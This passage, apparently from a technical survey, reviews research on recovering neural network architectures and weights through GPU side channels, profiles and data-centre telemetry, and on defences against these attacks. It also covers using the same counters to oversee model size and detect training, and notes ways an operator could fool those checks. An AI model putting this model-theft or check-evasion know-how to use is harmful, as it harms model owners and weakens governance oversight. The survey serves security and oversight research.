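These attackers all work without the data itself, but an attacker who has the data can copy the entire model. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on PCIe, the link between a computer's main processor and its GPU. The attacker in the paper is a customer who has bought a machine with a confidential model on it and wants to stop paying the licence fee. The processor and the GPU are both well protected, but the link between them is unencrypted. The researchers put a commercial bus analyser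 on that link and recorded the packets.

To prepare, the attackers ran networks they knew and built a database that matched each kernel's code to a type of layer. The command that launches a kernel also contains the layer's settings in plain form, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate them. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, for example, the number of filters is 95 words into the command that launches the usual convolution kernel. The weights cross the same link as the commands. Most of the work was reverse engineering Nvidia's undocumented formats and ordering millions of packets, only 1% to 2% of which were useful.

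Zhu and colleagues used the traffic for a single image to rebuild a small digit classifier, a VGG network and a ResNet on each of three Nvidia cards. Processing the recording took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, each copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which do nothing after training. The analyser's buffer of 4 gigabytes per direction was slightly too small for the traffic of a VGG-16 model of about 500 megabytes, but larger analysers were already on sale.

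Encrypting the link would stop this attack. Zhu and colleagues thought this would be difficult because ordinary GPUs of the time could not decrypt the traffic, but Nvidia now sells a confidential computing mode that encrypts it.

Encrypted contents aren't always safe. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used encrypted data to recover weights from networks running in a processor's protected mode. Some memory encryption turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value every time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats or changes.

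### Hiding or falsifying the traffic

Oblivious RAM would stop the attacks that rely on addresses, but Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) estimate in *NeuroUnlock* that it increases latency, the time a network takes to answer, about tenfold. Few companies would accept that delay in a commercial service.

Adding a little random traffic creates much less overhead, but it barely helps. An attack's layer error rate is the number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or change to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the true number of layers. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a network safe when this rate is near 1 or higher, but they report that random noise of 5% to 30% raised it only from 0.08 to 0.16 for DeepSniffer, an attack on GPUs.

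SparseLock, the defence that Shrivastava and Sarangi propose, hides the sizes by making every transfer the same size. The chip compresses and encrypts blocks of data, packs them into 60-kilobyte bins, fills any empty space with dummy data, and always reads or writes a whole bin. HuffDuff failed when the researchers tried it against this design. They estimate that the number of architectures an attacker would have to consider for VGG-16 rose from at most 70 to about 10^98.

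SparseLock ran 1.7 times as fast as an accelerator without it, because compression reduces the traffic. Compression alone gave a speed-up of 2.5 times, so the bins removed much of that gain. The protection was weaker for networks that had not been pruned. The correlation between memory traffic and the hidden layer parameters was still 0.57, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for two earlier defences. These figures come from simulators of the accelerator and its memory. The researchers built an FPGA prototype only to estimate the overheads.

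A developer can also make the attacker recover a wrong architecture by changing the program instead of the hardware. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this without altering the network's answers. It can split one convolutional layer into several smaller ones and join their results, insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged, or duplicate some channels and adjust the next layer to compensate. It can also stop the compiler from merging kernels. A search program tries combinations of these changes and keeps the ones that most mislead a simulated attacker within a time limit set by the user.

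The tests used real GPUs and a profiler that recorded counters for each operation, which provide less information than a full address trace. Even so, the unmodified networks leaked nearly all of their architecture. On networks for large images, an attacker who knew only how long each operation took had an error rate of 0.18 to 0.30. Adding the amount of data read from and written to off-chip memory cut this to about 0.03 or 0.04, and adding cache counters brought it below 0.005.

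The tool then raised the error rate for ResNet-18 to 2.44 and increased latency by 2%. The sequence the attacker recovered was 44 changes away from the true one, or 2.44 changes for each of the network's 18 layers. In another test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 input and 93 output channels.

But Li and colleagues tested an attacker who had learned only from ordinary networks and did not expect a disguise. Ahmadi and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of the disguising tool, which is public. Their attacker disguised 2,000 random networks and used most of them to train a model, of the kind used to translate human languages, to turn disguised layer sequences back into the originals. On 200 networks the model had not seen, the average error rate fell from 0.62 to 0.20. On four standard networks (two VGGs and two ResNets), it fell from 0.64 to 0.31. A VGG-11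 rebuilt this way and trained from scratch came within 1.4 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

The reversal works because the tool makes similar choices each time. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore proposed a random version, ReDLock, which decides at random whether to apply each possible change to each layer. It makes 20 disguised copies and keeps the one that the attacker reconstructs least accurately. Their own translation model still reduced the attacker's error rate from 0.74 to 0.60, well below the level they consider safe. ReDLock also doubled the latency of the standard networks. NeurObfuscator added 37% on the same networks, much more than the 2% that Li and colleagues reported for ResNet-18.

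Changes to the program have another weakness when the attacker holds a full address trace. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that these changes preserve the pattern of reads following writes, so the attacker can still see how the disguised layers connect. A layer that only passes its input on would look like a layer, but its position in the chain would be regular enough to raise suspicion.

### Memory inside the chip package

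These attacks work only if someone can capture the addresses. On the graphics cards that Zhu and colleagues used, the memory chips are soldered to the board next to the GPU, with wires running between them. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 instead use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor inside the same package and connect to it through thousands of microscopic wires. This memory is still off-chip, but the wires carrying the addresses stay inside the package, so an attacker would have to open it and reach them while the chip kept running.

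None of the experiments in this section read traffic from memory inside the chip package. Hua's attack needs a memory bus that an outsider can watch, and the simulations of SparseLock use DDR3, an older type of memory outside the package. Weerasena and Mishra argue that probing dense chips has become practical, and cite work that used light to extract decryption keys from a 28-nanometre FPGA and ion beams to extract data from wires inside chips. Those are laboratory attacks on single devices, and reading out a key is a much smaller job than following the full traffic of a modern GPU. In-package memory probably rules out a cheap attack, but apparently nobody has shown whether a well-funded laboratory could still succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that new kinds of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels.

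Recording every memory address would produce a lot of data, but a short stretch is enough to find the sizes of the matrices. An A100 can move about 2 terabytes per second, or roughly 31 billion requests of 64 bytes. If each request took up 8 bytes in the trace, and the recorder could keep pace, a 64-gigabyte buffer would fill in about a quarter of a second. At 2 terabytes per second, Llama 3.1 8B reads all its weights in about 8 milliseconds and then repeats the same pattern for the next token. The buffer would therefore hold about 30 repetitions, of which only one is needed.

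In-package memory keeps out someone with a probe, but it does not limit what the chip can record about itself. The memory controller, the part of the processor that sends memory requests, handles every address. If the chip logged those addresses for an inspector, the inspector would get the trace that Hua's attacker had to capture from outside, without opening the package.

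## Experiments with per-kernel and whole-run GPU profiles

Nvidia's tools record profiles, so a governance log is much more likely to contain a profile than an address trace. Researchers have tested how much an observer can learn from profiles with one row per kernel and from profiles summed over a whole run, which lose the order of the kernels.

### Turning a list of kernels into a list of layers

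Hu and colleagues wanted to show that a thief could copy the architecture of a network inside a device such as a self-driving car's computer. Their attack, later named DeepSniffer, assumes the thief can probe two sets of wires. Those between the main processor and the GPU show when each kernel starts and ends, and those between the GPU and its memory show every read and write.

However, they ran the networks on an Nvidia K40 GPU and collected the data with nvprof, Nvidia's profiler, instead of probing wires. Their results therefore show what someone could learn from a detailed log of a GPU's activity, but not whether a thief could capture the same data from outside.

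They describe each kernel by six numbers:

- its duration
- the bytes it read from off-chip memory
- the bytes it wrote
- the ratio of bytes read to bytes written
- the ratio of the bytes that the previous kernel wrote to the bytes that this one wrote
- its dependency distance, which is how far back in the sequence its oldest input comes from

Some layers are easy to tell apart this way. A ReLU layer writes as much as the layer before it, so its fifth number is about 1. For a pooling layer that halves the width and height of an image, that number is about 4. An add layer at the end of a shortcut has a large dependency distance. But normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, also write as much as they receive, and so do some of the kernels inside a convolution. Hu and colleagues misclassified about 30% of kernels when they classified each one on its own.

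Speech recognition has a similar problem, because a single sound is often ambiguous without the words around it. Layers also follow a predictable order. Normalisation and then ReLU often follow a convolution, while a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after one, because two weighted sums in a row can do no more than one. Hu and colleagues therefore used a speech recognition model, a small neural network that processes the kernels in order and retains information about earlier ones. For each kernel, it estimates the probability of each of seven layer types. A decoding method called connectionist temporal classification then merges neighbouring kernels from the same layer, such as the ten kernels of one convolution, and searches for the most probable sequence of layers.

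To train this model, the researchers generated 8,500 random networks from common building blocks, with random sizes, shortcuts and parallel branches. They ran each one on the GPU, used 80% of the profiles for training and kept the rest for validation. They then tried the model on well-known designs outside this collection, so the test was reconstruction and not identification. The results, as layer error rates, were:

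| Network | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet | 0.132 |

Even the worst result, for a network designed by a computer search, is about one mistake in every eight layers. The mistakes also tend to be minor. For ResNet-34, the model found all the convolutional, fully connected and add layers, and its errors were extra ReLU layers, which don't change any sizes.

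Much of this accuracy comes from knowing how people usually design networks. Taking the surrounding layers into account lowered the error rate from 0.18 to 0.065 on simple chains of layers and from 0.5 to 0.104 on networks with shortcuts or branches. A design that broke the usual conventions would probably be harder to recover. Hu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so someone attacking a language model would have to retrain the sequence model on networks with attention layers. But a language model repeats the same block dozens of times, which gives the attacker dozens of chances to read it correctly.

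### Connections and sizes

An architecture includes the connections between layers as well as the layers themselves. DeepSniffer finds these connections by matching the memory addresses one layer writes to with those a later layer reads from. If no later layer appears to read a layer's output, the attack links that layer to the next one in the sequence.

The sixth number in the list above also comes from addresses. Hu and colleagues include an address trace in the data they took from nvprof, but they don't explain how they got one from a tool that normally reports counters. A governance log with durations and byte counts would supply only the first five numbers. Hu and colleagues did not test the attack with just those five, but it may lose little accuracy. In the NeurObfuscator experiments, Li and colleagues' attacker had only counters for each operation, including duration and off-chip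 traffic, and still reached an error rate of 0.03 or 0.04.

For a standard design, the list of layers also reveals most of the connections. An add layer needs two inputs of the same size, and in a ResNet one of them nearly always comes from the start of the block. Assuming this would be much less reliable in a new design with many branches, where several earlier layers may have outputs of the right size. There may be other ways to find the missing connections. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, a research post, describes using a GPU's raw performance events to reconstruct where a running model keeps its data in memory.

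DeepSniffer estimates layer sizes using the method described earlier, starting from the ReLU layers and working outwards. Its estimates of input and output sizes were up to 98% accurate, except for fully connected layers. The data copied between the main processor and the GPU gives the size of the network's first input and last output.

Hu and colleagues carried out all the steps on one network, ResNet-18. The reconstruction missed a normalisation layer near the start and added a ReLU layer near the end, but neither mistake affected the sizes. The filter widths and strides remained uncertain, so the researchers had to assume plausible values. More than one set of dimensions fitted the data, much as with AlexNet.

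An approximate copy can still be useful to an attacker. Hu and colleagues used theirs to make adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them as something the attacker has chosen. Attackers usually train substitute networks, find changes that fool them, and hope that the same changes fool the victim. Images made with substitutes from other network families fooled ResNet-18 in 14.6% to 25.5% of attempts. The success rate rose to 43% with substitutes from the ResNet family and to 75.9% with the reconstructed copies.

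### How much noise the method tolerates

Adding random noise to the byte counts, an obvious way to protect a log, did little to stop DeepSniffer when Hu and colleagues tested it. The layer error rate rose from 0.08 without noise to 0.09 with 10% noise, and 30% noise only doubled the rate. The durations remained exact, so the model still had one reliable measurement for each kernel.

This test measured only the sequence of layers. Sizes are more sensitive to error because the calculation relies on exact division, but rounding to commonly used numbers can make up for the lost precision. If the byte count for the query matrix of Llama 3.1 8B could be off by 5% in either direction, the width would lie between about 3,992 and 4,197. Designers usually choose multiples of 128, and only 4,096, the true width, falls in that range. If the count could be off by 30%, the range would contain ten multiples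 of 128.

Random noise also averages out. If a log adds independent noise to each record, averaging 100 records of the same kernel cuts a 30% error to about 3%. A language model runs the same kernels for every token, so collecting 100 records would take only a few seconds. To protect the sizes, the log would have to distort every record of a kernel by the same amount, or round so coarsely that different designs gave the same number.

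*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) argues that durations and memory traffic become unreliable when a GPU uses unified memory. Normally, a program copies its data to the GPU before it launches a kernel. With unified memory, the data stays in the main processor's memory until a kernel first needs it, and then moves one page (a small fixed-size block) at a time. A kernel's duration therefore includes the time it spends waiting for pages. Its reads from the GPU's own memory also no longer match the size of its input, because some of the data goes straight from the main processor into the GPU's cache.

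Wang and colleagues ran one image network ten times on a Titan RTX GPU and scored eight measurements. The score divides how much a measurement varies between layers by how much it varies between runs of the same layer, so a high score means a clear signal. Writes to the cache scored highest, at 873, and kernel duration scored 16.6. Reads from off-chip memory scored lowest, at 2.6. Their standard deviation across runs was about half their average, which is more than the noise in any of Hu and colleagues' tests.

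But unified memory also creates new signals. Each time a kernel accesses a page that isn't on the GPU, the request and the transfer leave a record. The amount of data transferred for a convolutional layer was almost exactly the size of its filters, so an observer can work out the number of weights more directly than from ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues trained a sequence model like DeepSniffer's on the sizes of these transfers and the delays before them, together with cache reads and writes. It recovered the layer sequences of eight image networks with an average accuracy of about 95% (a layer error rate of 0.05). With only the sizes or only the delays, the accuracy was about 50%.

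The paper therefore largely resolves the problem it raises, because unified memory degrades one set of measurements but provides another. However, Wang and colleagues did not score the first set under ordinary memory management, so it is unclear how much unified memory degraded it. The transfers also happen when a kernel first uses the data. If a company loaded its whole model onto the GPU before answering any queries, there would be few transfers afterwards, and ordinary memory traffic would again be a good guide to layer sizes.

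### Identifying a network from whole-run totals

All these methods depend on the order of the kernels. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) does not use that order. It uses nvprof in a mode that adds up each kernel's activity over a whole run. For each kernel name, the profile gives the number of calls, the total time, and the average, shortest and longest call. It also gives similar totals for the program's calls to Nvidia's software, and a few readings such as clock speed, temperature and power. An earlier version of the attack was called EZClone.

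The attack identifies networks but does not reconstruct them. Anwar and colleagues profiled 90 candidate networks and trained ordinary classifiers to identify the network behind each profile. The earlier identification attacks they list used between 5 and 20 candidates. The 90 include 24 networks counted twice, once for each of two software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

The best classifier, a random forest, was 100% accurate. The detailed results for this test cover the 60 PyTorch networks, 56 that classify images and four that process text. Accuracy was also 100% in a further test that added TensorFlow profiles. Anwar and colleagues do not report separate scores for the six TensorFlow language models, which include GPT-2 and Gemma.

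Such a high score is possible because repeated runs of the same network produced nearly identical profiles. Several classifiers could identify the network almost every time from just three numbers: the total and average time in one matrix multiplication kernel, and the total time in one kernel that convolutions use. For most classifiers, one profile of each candidate network was enough training data, so adding a candidate takes about a minute of measurement.

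But the conditions were unusually regular. Every profile covered exactly ten inferences (runs of the finished network), with one input at a time and all input values set to zero. Anwar and colleagues did not test conditions like those of a real service, where the number of queries, the batch size and the length of the texts would vary, and the total times in the log would vary with them.

They did test what happens when the attacker's setup differs from the victim's:

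| Training profiles | Test profiles | Best classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 8000 GPU | Tesla T4 GPU | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| Tesla T4 GPU | Quadro RTX 8000 GPU | 74.6% | 45.3% |
| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 64.1% | 41.1% |

The random forest identified every network when tested under the conditions it was trained on, but fewer than half on a different GPU. The two GPUs belong to the same Nvidia generation, so the drop could be larger between, say, an A100 and a newer chip. An attacker would not know in advance which classifier to trust. Network families were easier to recognise, and the best classifier identified them correctly about 96% of the time on a different GPU.

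These drops matter less for a governance log, because its reader would usually know the GPU model and could profile the candidates on the same model. The reader might not know which software was used, but could collect profiles for several frameworks. When the training data included both PyTorch and TensorFlow profiles, the random forest was again right every time.

Small changes to the victim's network did not lower the random forest's score. It still scored 100% after the researchers replaced the final 1,000-class image classification layer with a 10-class one, and on networks from which they had pruned half the weights. The pruning result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers set individual weights to zero without making any matrix smaller, so an ordinary GPU would run the same kernels as before.

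Every network in these tests was on the classifier's list of candidates. If a company ran a new design, the classifier would still pick a name from that list, probably that of the most similar public network. The name might reveal the design's family but not its layer sizes.

### What kernel names add

InferNet's profiles contain times, call counts and, most importantly, kernel names, but not counts of the bytes that kernels read and wrote in the GPU's memory. A kernel's name often gives its layer type directly, but a log of memory traffic might leave names out. DeepSniffer did not use names, so it had to infer each kernel's layer type from its behaviour.

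One of the kernel names in InferNet's results is "volta_sgemm_128x64_tn". "Volta" is a generation of Nvidia GPUs, "sgemm" means matrix multiplication with four-byte numbers, and "128x64" is the size of the block that one group of threads calculates at a time. The block is only part of the matrix, but Nvidia's library chooses a block size to suit the matrix, so the name is also a clue to the matrix's dimensions.

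Most of the classifiers identified the right network out of 60 in more than half of the tests, even when given only a list of the kernels that ran, without times or counts. Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. The random forest still scored 100% when the GPU kernels were removed and only the program's calls to Nvidia's software were left, though most other classifiers did worse. Classifiers given only clock speeds, temperature and power scored 61.3% at best.

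The number of kernel calls can reveal part of a design even to someone with no list of candidates. Anwar and colleagues show a profile of ten inferences by RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million weights. It contains 720 calls to one matrix multiplication kernel and 240 to another, or 72 and 24 per inference. This version of RoBERTa has 24 blocks. If the query, key and value matrices are merged, each block needs four multiplications by a weight matrix, which gives 96 per inference, the sum of 72 and 24. Someone who knew the number of inferences could therefore guess from the call totals, without the order of the calls or any memory addresses, that the model has 24 blocks, or perhaps a divisor of 24.

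Deleting the kernel names from a log would stop a classifier like InferNet's from matching kernels to those of known networks. Replacing the names with random codes that change from one log to the next would also stop it, but the call counts would still show how often the network repeats each operation. Neither change would do much to stop DeepSniffer, which never used names. A log that kept the names, order and byte counts would make reconstruction easier than in either experiment, because its reader would already know most layer types and could start by working out the sizes.

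Anwar and colleagues suggest other defences, such as rounding the numbers in a profile, running kernels in a random order or adding dummy work, but they tested none of them. Rounding seems promising against their attack, which relies on small timing differences, and it would add no work for the GPU.

### Using the same counters to check a provider

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses per-kernel counters for oversight. Its system, WAVE, checks the size of the model a company is running. This could protect a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider has substituted a smaller one. It could also help a regulator enforce an upper limit on model size.

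The researchers published their code as sept-usc's *Wave*, which collects the counters with Nsight Compute, an Nvidia profiler. They tested it on three GPUs, including the H100, a data-centre chip. One test compares the number of bytes that a kernel loads for the query, key and value matrices with a theoretical prediction. The prediction reverses the earlier Llama calculation by working from the dimensions to the bytes.

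To check a claim about a model's size, the program searches for an architecture that fits the counters but violates the claim. For example, if a provider promises a minimum size and the search finds a smaller model that fits them, the provider may be cheating. The tests set the promised minimum at 75% of the model's true size, where the search should find nothing, and at 125%, where it should find a violation. They cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. In each test, the model generates two tokens, and the check uses only the second.

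An operator subject to an upper limit has a reason to make the model look smaller. The researchers simulated this by splitting some of the weight-matrix multiplications into several smaller ones, one of the tricks NeurObfuscator uses. They tried one model without splits, three with every layer split and ten with between one and five layers split at random.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that WAVE tells families of inference workloads apart with 87% to 93% accuracy, using 24 counters for each kernel. That accuracy may not apply to the checks on model size, which are a different task. They put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a task takes 13 to 54 times as long. Their own method reads nine measurements once a second, with no measurable slowdown.

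No company would accept such a delay on every query, but an inspector could profile just a sample. Profiling one token in 10,000 at the slowest of these speeds would add about 0.5% to the total time, and a single token passes through every block of the model. Cheating is a harder problem, because an operator who noticed the slowdown could switch to the promised model while the profiler was running. On current commercial GPUs, someone who controls the host computer can also reset or forge the counters.

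The full title of the WAVE paper includes the phrase "privacy-preserving model oversight", and the counters do not contain weights, users' questions or the model's answers. However, WAVE can check a model's size only because the counters depend on the width of its layers and the number of its blocks, so anyone who holds the raw counters can try to calculate these architectural dimensions. A provider could keep the dimensions confidential if the search ran inside a protected program that reported to the inspector only whether the model was within the limit, and then deleted the counters.

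## Experiments with low-rate telemetry from whole machines

Profilers slow programs down too much to run all the time, so data centres mostly keep telemetry. One reading can cover thousands of kernels, and nothing in it marks where a layer begins or ends. An observer might still want to learn from such a record whether the machine is training a network, which known network it is running, and how large the layers are. Researchers have had good results with the first two, but none of the studies below tested the third.

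### What Nvidia's memory readings measure

In NVML, Nvidia's basic monitoring interface, "memory utilisation" is the percentage of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its off-chip memory. It doesn't measure how full the memory is or how much data was moved, and a reading of 100% doesn't mean that the memory was moving data as fast as it could. GPU utilisation is the percentage of recent time in which at least one kernel, however small, was running. Weakley, Michael and colleagues warn in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* that it doesn't show how much of the GPU's computing power a job used.

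The finer memory reading from DCGM, Nvidia's tool for data centres, is the fraction of clock cycles in which the memory is busy. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) converts this fraction into an amount of data by multiplying it by the memory's maximum speed and the length of time. If an A100 that can move 2 terabytes per second shows 75% for ten seconds, the estimate is 15 terabytes. This assumes that every busy cycle moves as much data as the memory allows, so the estimate is probably too high for some programs.

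Their data come from Perlmutter, an American supercomputer that records these counters every ten seconds. They analysed 75,703 jobs from one month to find out how well the jobs used the GPUs, and did not try to identify any networks.

Memory in use is a separate reading, in megabytes, that includes activations and scratch space as well as weights. Serving programs such as vLLM also tend to reserve most of the GPU's memory when they start, in which case the reading reflects a setting rather than the size of the model. DCGM reports traffic on the links between chips directly, in bytes per second.

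### Is the machine training a network?

A network answers a query by running its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it. During training, the chip repeats this cycle thousands of times.

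Rahman and Tajdari tested whether basic telemetry is enough to recognise training. Once a second, they recorded nine signals that NVML provides on any recent Nvidia GPU:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over PCIe, the link to the main processor

They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. The training runs included image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights. For comparison, they recorded trained networks answering queries, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

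The researchers cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power and how closely a signal resembled itself a few seconds earlier. A random forest then classified each window by whether the GPU was training, with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training windows and misclassified 3.1% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

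That headline figure covers nearly the whole collection, including runs in which the researchers had disguised the training. On ordinary work alone, the classifier was right 97.6% of the time for workloads absent from its training data, and always right for new runs of workloads it had been trained on. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, it scored above 99%. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

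Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. A simple threshold on that ratio would not have separated training from other work, so the classifier needs data on how the signals change over time.

The version they propose for actual use has two stages. The first separates neural networks from other programs, and relies heavily on peak memory use and power draw. The second separates training from answering queries, using only the shape and rhythm of the signals and ignoring the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed. This second decision matters most for rules on training, and it can be made without knowing how much memory the model takes up.

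Rahman and Tajdari cite two earlier studies as evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. One is an MIT contest, described below, in which every labelled job was training a neural network. The other citation gives the title of a 2025 paper by Weakley and colleagues, but links to their paper on GPU monitoring at Indiana University.

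The Indiana system stores one record for each program that ran on a GPU, with its duration, the share of time the GPU was active and the peak memory use. Weakley and colleagues had a panel of experts sort 645 applications into AI and other work, based on the applications' names and the descriptions of the research projects. The panel classed 53% as AI. The researchers used the telemetry only to measure how busy the GPUs were, and found that 53% of the 295,470 jobs that requested a GPU never used it. They therefore did not test whether telemetry can answer any of the three questions.

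### Which known network is it?

MIT's Supercloud cluster keeps unusually dense telemetry. According to *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), it records every GPU assigned to a job ten times a second using Nvidia's standard command-line tool, whereas the public logs from Microsoft's clusters and the Blue Waters supercomputer contain one GPU reading a minute. Samsi and colleagues released the Supercloud data partly to help operators detect policy violations.

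*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of this data into a public contest. It covers 3,430 labelled jobs that trained 26 known networks on the cluster. Twenty of the networks process images: three VGGs, six ResNets, two Inceptions and nine U-Nets, which outline objects. Two process text, and four process graphs, such as the structure of a molecule.

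Contestants have to name the network from about 60 seconds of readings from one GPU. Each example contains 540 readings of seven signals: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, the temperatures of the GPU and its memory, and power draw.

Tang and colleagues' own best result, 93.0%, came from a random forest. They reduced the 3,780 numbers in each example to 28, which describe how much each signal varied and how closely each pair of signals rose and fell together, and gave these to the forest. This method ignores the order of the readings. Neural networks that processed the readings in order reached 92.1%.

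The 93.0% is for a minute from the middle of the job. The best scores were about 91% for a minute chosen at random and 83% for the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first minute is harder because jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network.

These scores may overstate how well the classifier would do on jobs it has never seen. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the contest treats each GPU's recording as a separate example. The sizes of the training and test sets are exactly what a random 80/20 split of the recordings would give, so recordings from the same job probably ended up in both. GPUs that share a job often behave almost identically, so the classifier could have recognised the job instead of the network. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this problem by keeping all the windows from a run in the same set.

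The contest tests only identification. It can't show whether telemetry separates training from other work, because the labelled data contained no other work. It does suggest that telemetry is sensitive to the size of a network. The nine U-Nets account for about 40% of the jobs, and their labels, which run from U3-32 to U5-128, suggest that they differ in depth and width. A classifier that confused them could not have reached 93%. However, the classifier was choosing from a list of candidates that included all nine.

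In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues tested how well an attacker could recognise versions that were not on the list. They used Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers that run neural networks inside other devices. Any user of a Jetson board can run Nvidia's monitoring tool, so the attacker needs no special privileges. The tool reports the whole machine's memory use, GPU load and load on each CPU core.

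By default, the tool takes one reading a second. Patwari and colleagues set it to take one every millisecond but got one about every 1.6 milliseconds, over 60 times as often as at MIT. Their experiment therefore shows what can be learned from machine-wide totals without kernel boundaries, but not what can be learned from a slow log.

The researchers used 20 image-classification networks from eight families, and trained a classifier to identify a network's family using recordings of 12 of them. It was right 99% of the time on new recordings of those 12 networks and 87.2% of the time on the other eight. For example, it was trained on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, then tested on whether it placed ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 in the same family. The classifier predicted only the family, whereas Anwar and colleagues could identify the exact version from whole-run profiles.

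Memory use was the most informative signal. A classifier using it alone scored within one percentage point of one using all the signals. On a Jetson board, the main processor and the GPU share one memory, so this reading includes the network's weights and activations. The researchers rescaled every recording to run from 0 to 1, so the classifier received the shape of the memory curve but not the number of megabytes, which would have given more information about the network's size.

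That shape may not appear on a busy server that has kept the same model in memory for days. Each recording covers a program that starts up, loads an image, loads the network and classifies the image. The classifier needed seven or eight seconds from the middle of this sequence to reach its best accuracy, and did much worse with less than three. Classifying one image takes far less time than that, so the curve probably shows mostly how the program loads the network.

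The attack also assumes that nothing else is running. When the researchers ran an encryption program at the same time, accuracy on the 12 familiar networks depended on how much data that program was handling:

| Data handled by the encryption program | Correct family |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 10 megabytes | 86.4% |
| 50 megabytes | 42.6% |
| 100 megabytes | 16.9% |

Random guessing among eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. This kind of noise affects a data centre's telemetry less if each job has its own GPUs and the log covers each GPU separately.

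Knowing even just a network's architecture family helps an attacker. Patwari and colleagues altered images to fool a DenseNet that was about 83% accurate on unaltered ones. Images altered using networks from the wrong family cut its accuracy no lower than 51%, while images altered using three DenseNets cut it to 28%. One of the three had the same architecture as the victim, which may explain part of the difference.

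These results complicate the claim that telemetry protects confidential designs. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine signals as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or hyperparameters. But five of the nine are also in the MIT data, where seven signals were enough to identify most of the networks. The MIT readings were taken about nine times as often, and Tang and colleagues did not test a slower rate. A slower log might identify networks nearly as well if it covered a longer period, since the 28 numbers do not depend on the readings being close together. Each reading would have to be a snapshot, though, because averaging over a second would smooth out the fast changes.

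### Could telemetry reveal layer sizes?

Individual layers run far too quickly for low-rate telemetry to capture. If Llama 3.1 8B generates 100 tokens a second on an A100, it spends 10 milliseconds on each token, or about 0.3 milliseconds on each of its 32 blocks. The MIT system would take one reading every ten tokens, and a once-per-second log would take one every hundred. Even Patwari and colleagues' readings would each span about five blocks.

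Totals over a longer period are more informative. In the earlier example, an A100 moved about 15 terabytes in ten seconds. If an observer knew that it had generated 1,000 tokens in that time, one after another, the traffic would come to 15 gigabytes per token, which is about the size of the weights that Llama 3.1 8B reads for each token at two bytes per weight. The telemetry does not include the number of tokens, but a company's billing records might. If the GPU were serving several users at once, it would read the weights once for all of them in each pass through the model, so the observer would need to know the number of passes rather than the number of tokens.

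The total size of the weights does not determine a model's depth and width. Each block of Llama 3.1 8B has 13 × 4,096² weights, and there are 32 blocks. A model whose blocks had the same proportions would have exactly as many weights in its blocks if it had 8 blocks, each 8,192 wide, or 128 blocks, each 2,048 wide.

Traffic between chips could, in principle, distinguish these designs. Suppose two GPUs share the model by each holding half of every matrix. In the usual arrangement, they exchange partial results twice per block, and each time they send one number for every unit of the model's width. Link traffic therefore grows with the width times the number of blocks, while memory traffic grows with the square of the width times the number of blocks. At two bytes per number, the three designs would compare as follows:

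| Design | Weights in the blocks | Bytes each GPU sends per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks, 8,192 wide | 7.0 billion | 262,144 |
| 32 blocks, 4,096 wide | 7.0 billion | 524,288 |
| 128 blocks, 2,048 wide | 7.0 billion | 1,048,576 |

The calculation needs only totals, so one reading every ten seconds could be enough. None of these studies tried it, and it would work only if the observer knew the number of tokens and guessed the proportions of the blocks correctly, and if the software sent nothing but the results. However, Nvidia's communication library sometimes attaches a marker to every piece of a short message, which doubles its size. Adjacent rows of the table also differ by a factor of two, so an observer who did not know about the markers could easily pick the wrong design.

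## Attacks by another program on the same processor

An ordinary program can't read another program's memory, and often has no access to the machine's telemetry. But programs on one computer usually share parts of its processor, so each affects how fast the others run. A program can therefore infer what another is doing by timing its own work. Researchers have recovered network architectures this way, first on CPUs and later on GPUs.

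### What a shared cache reveals

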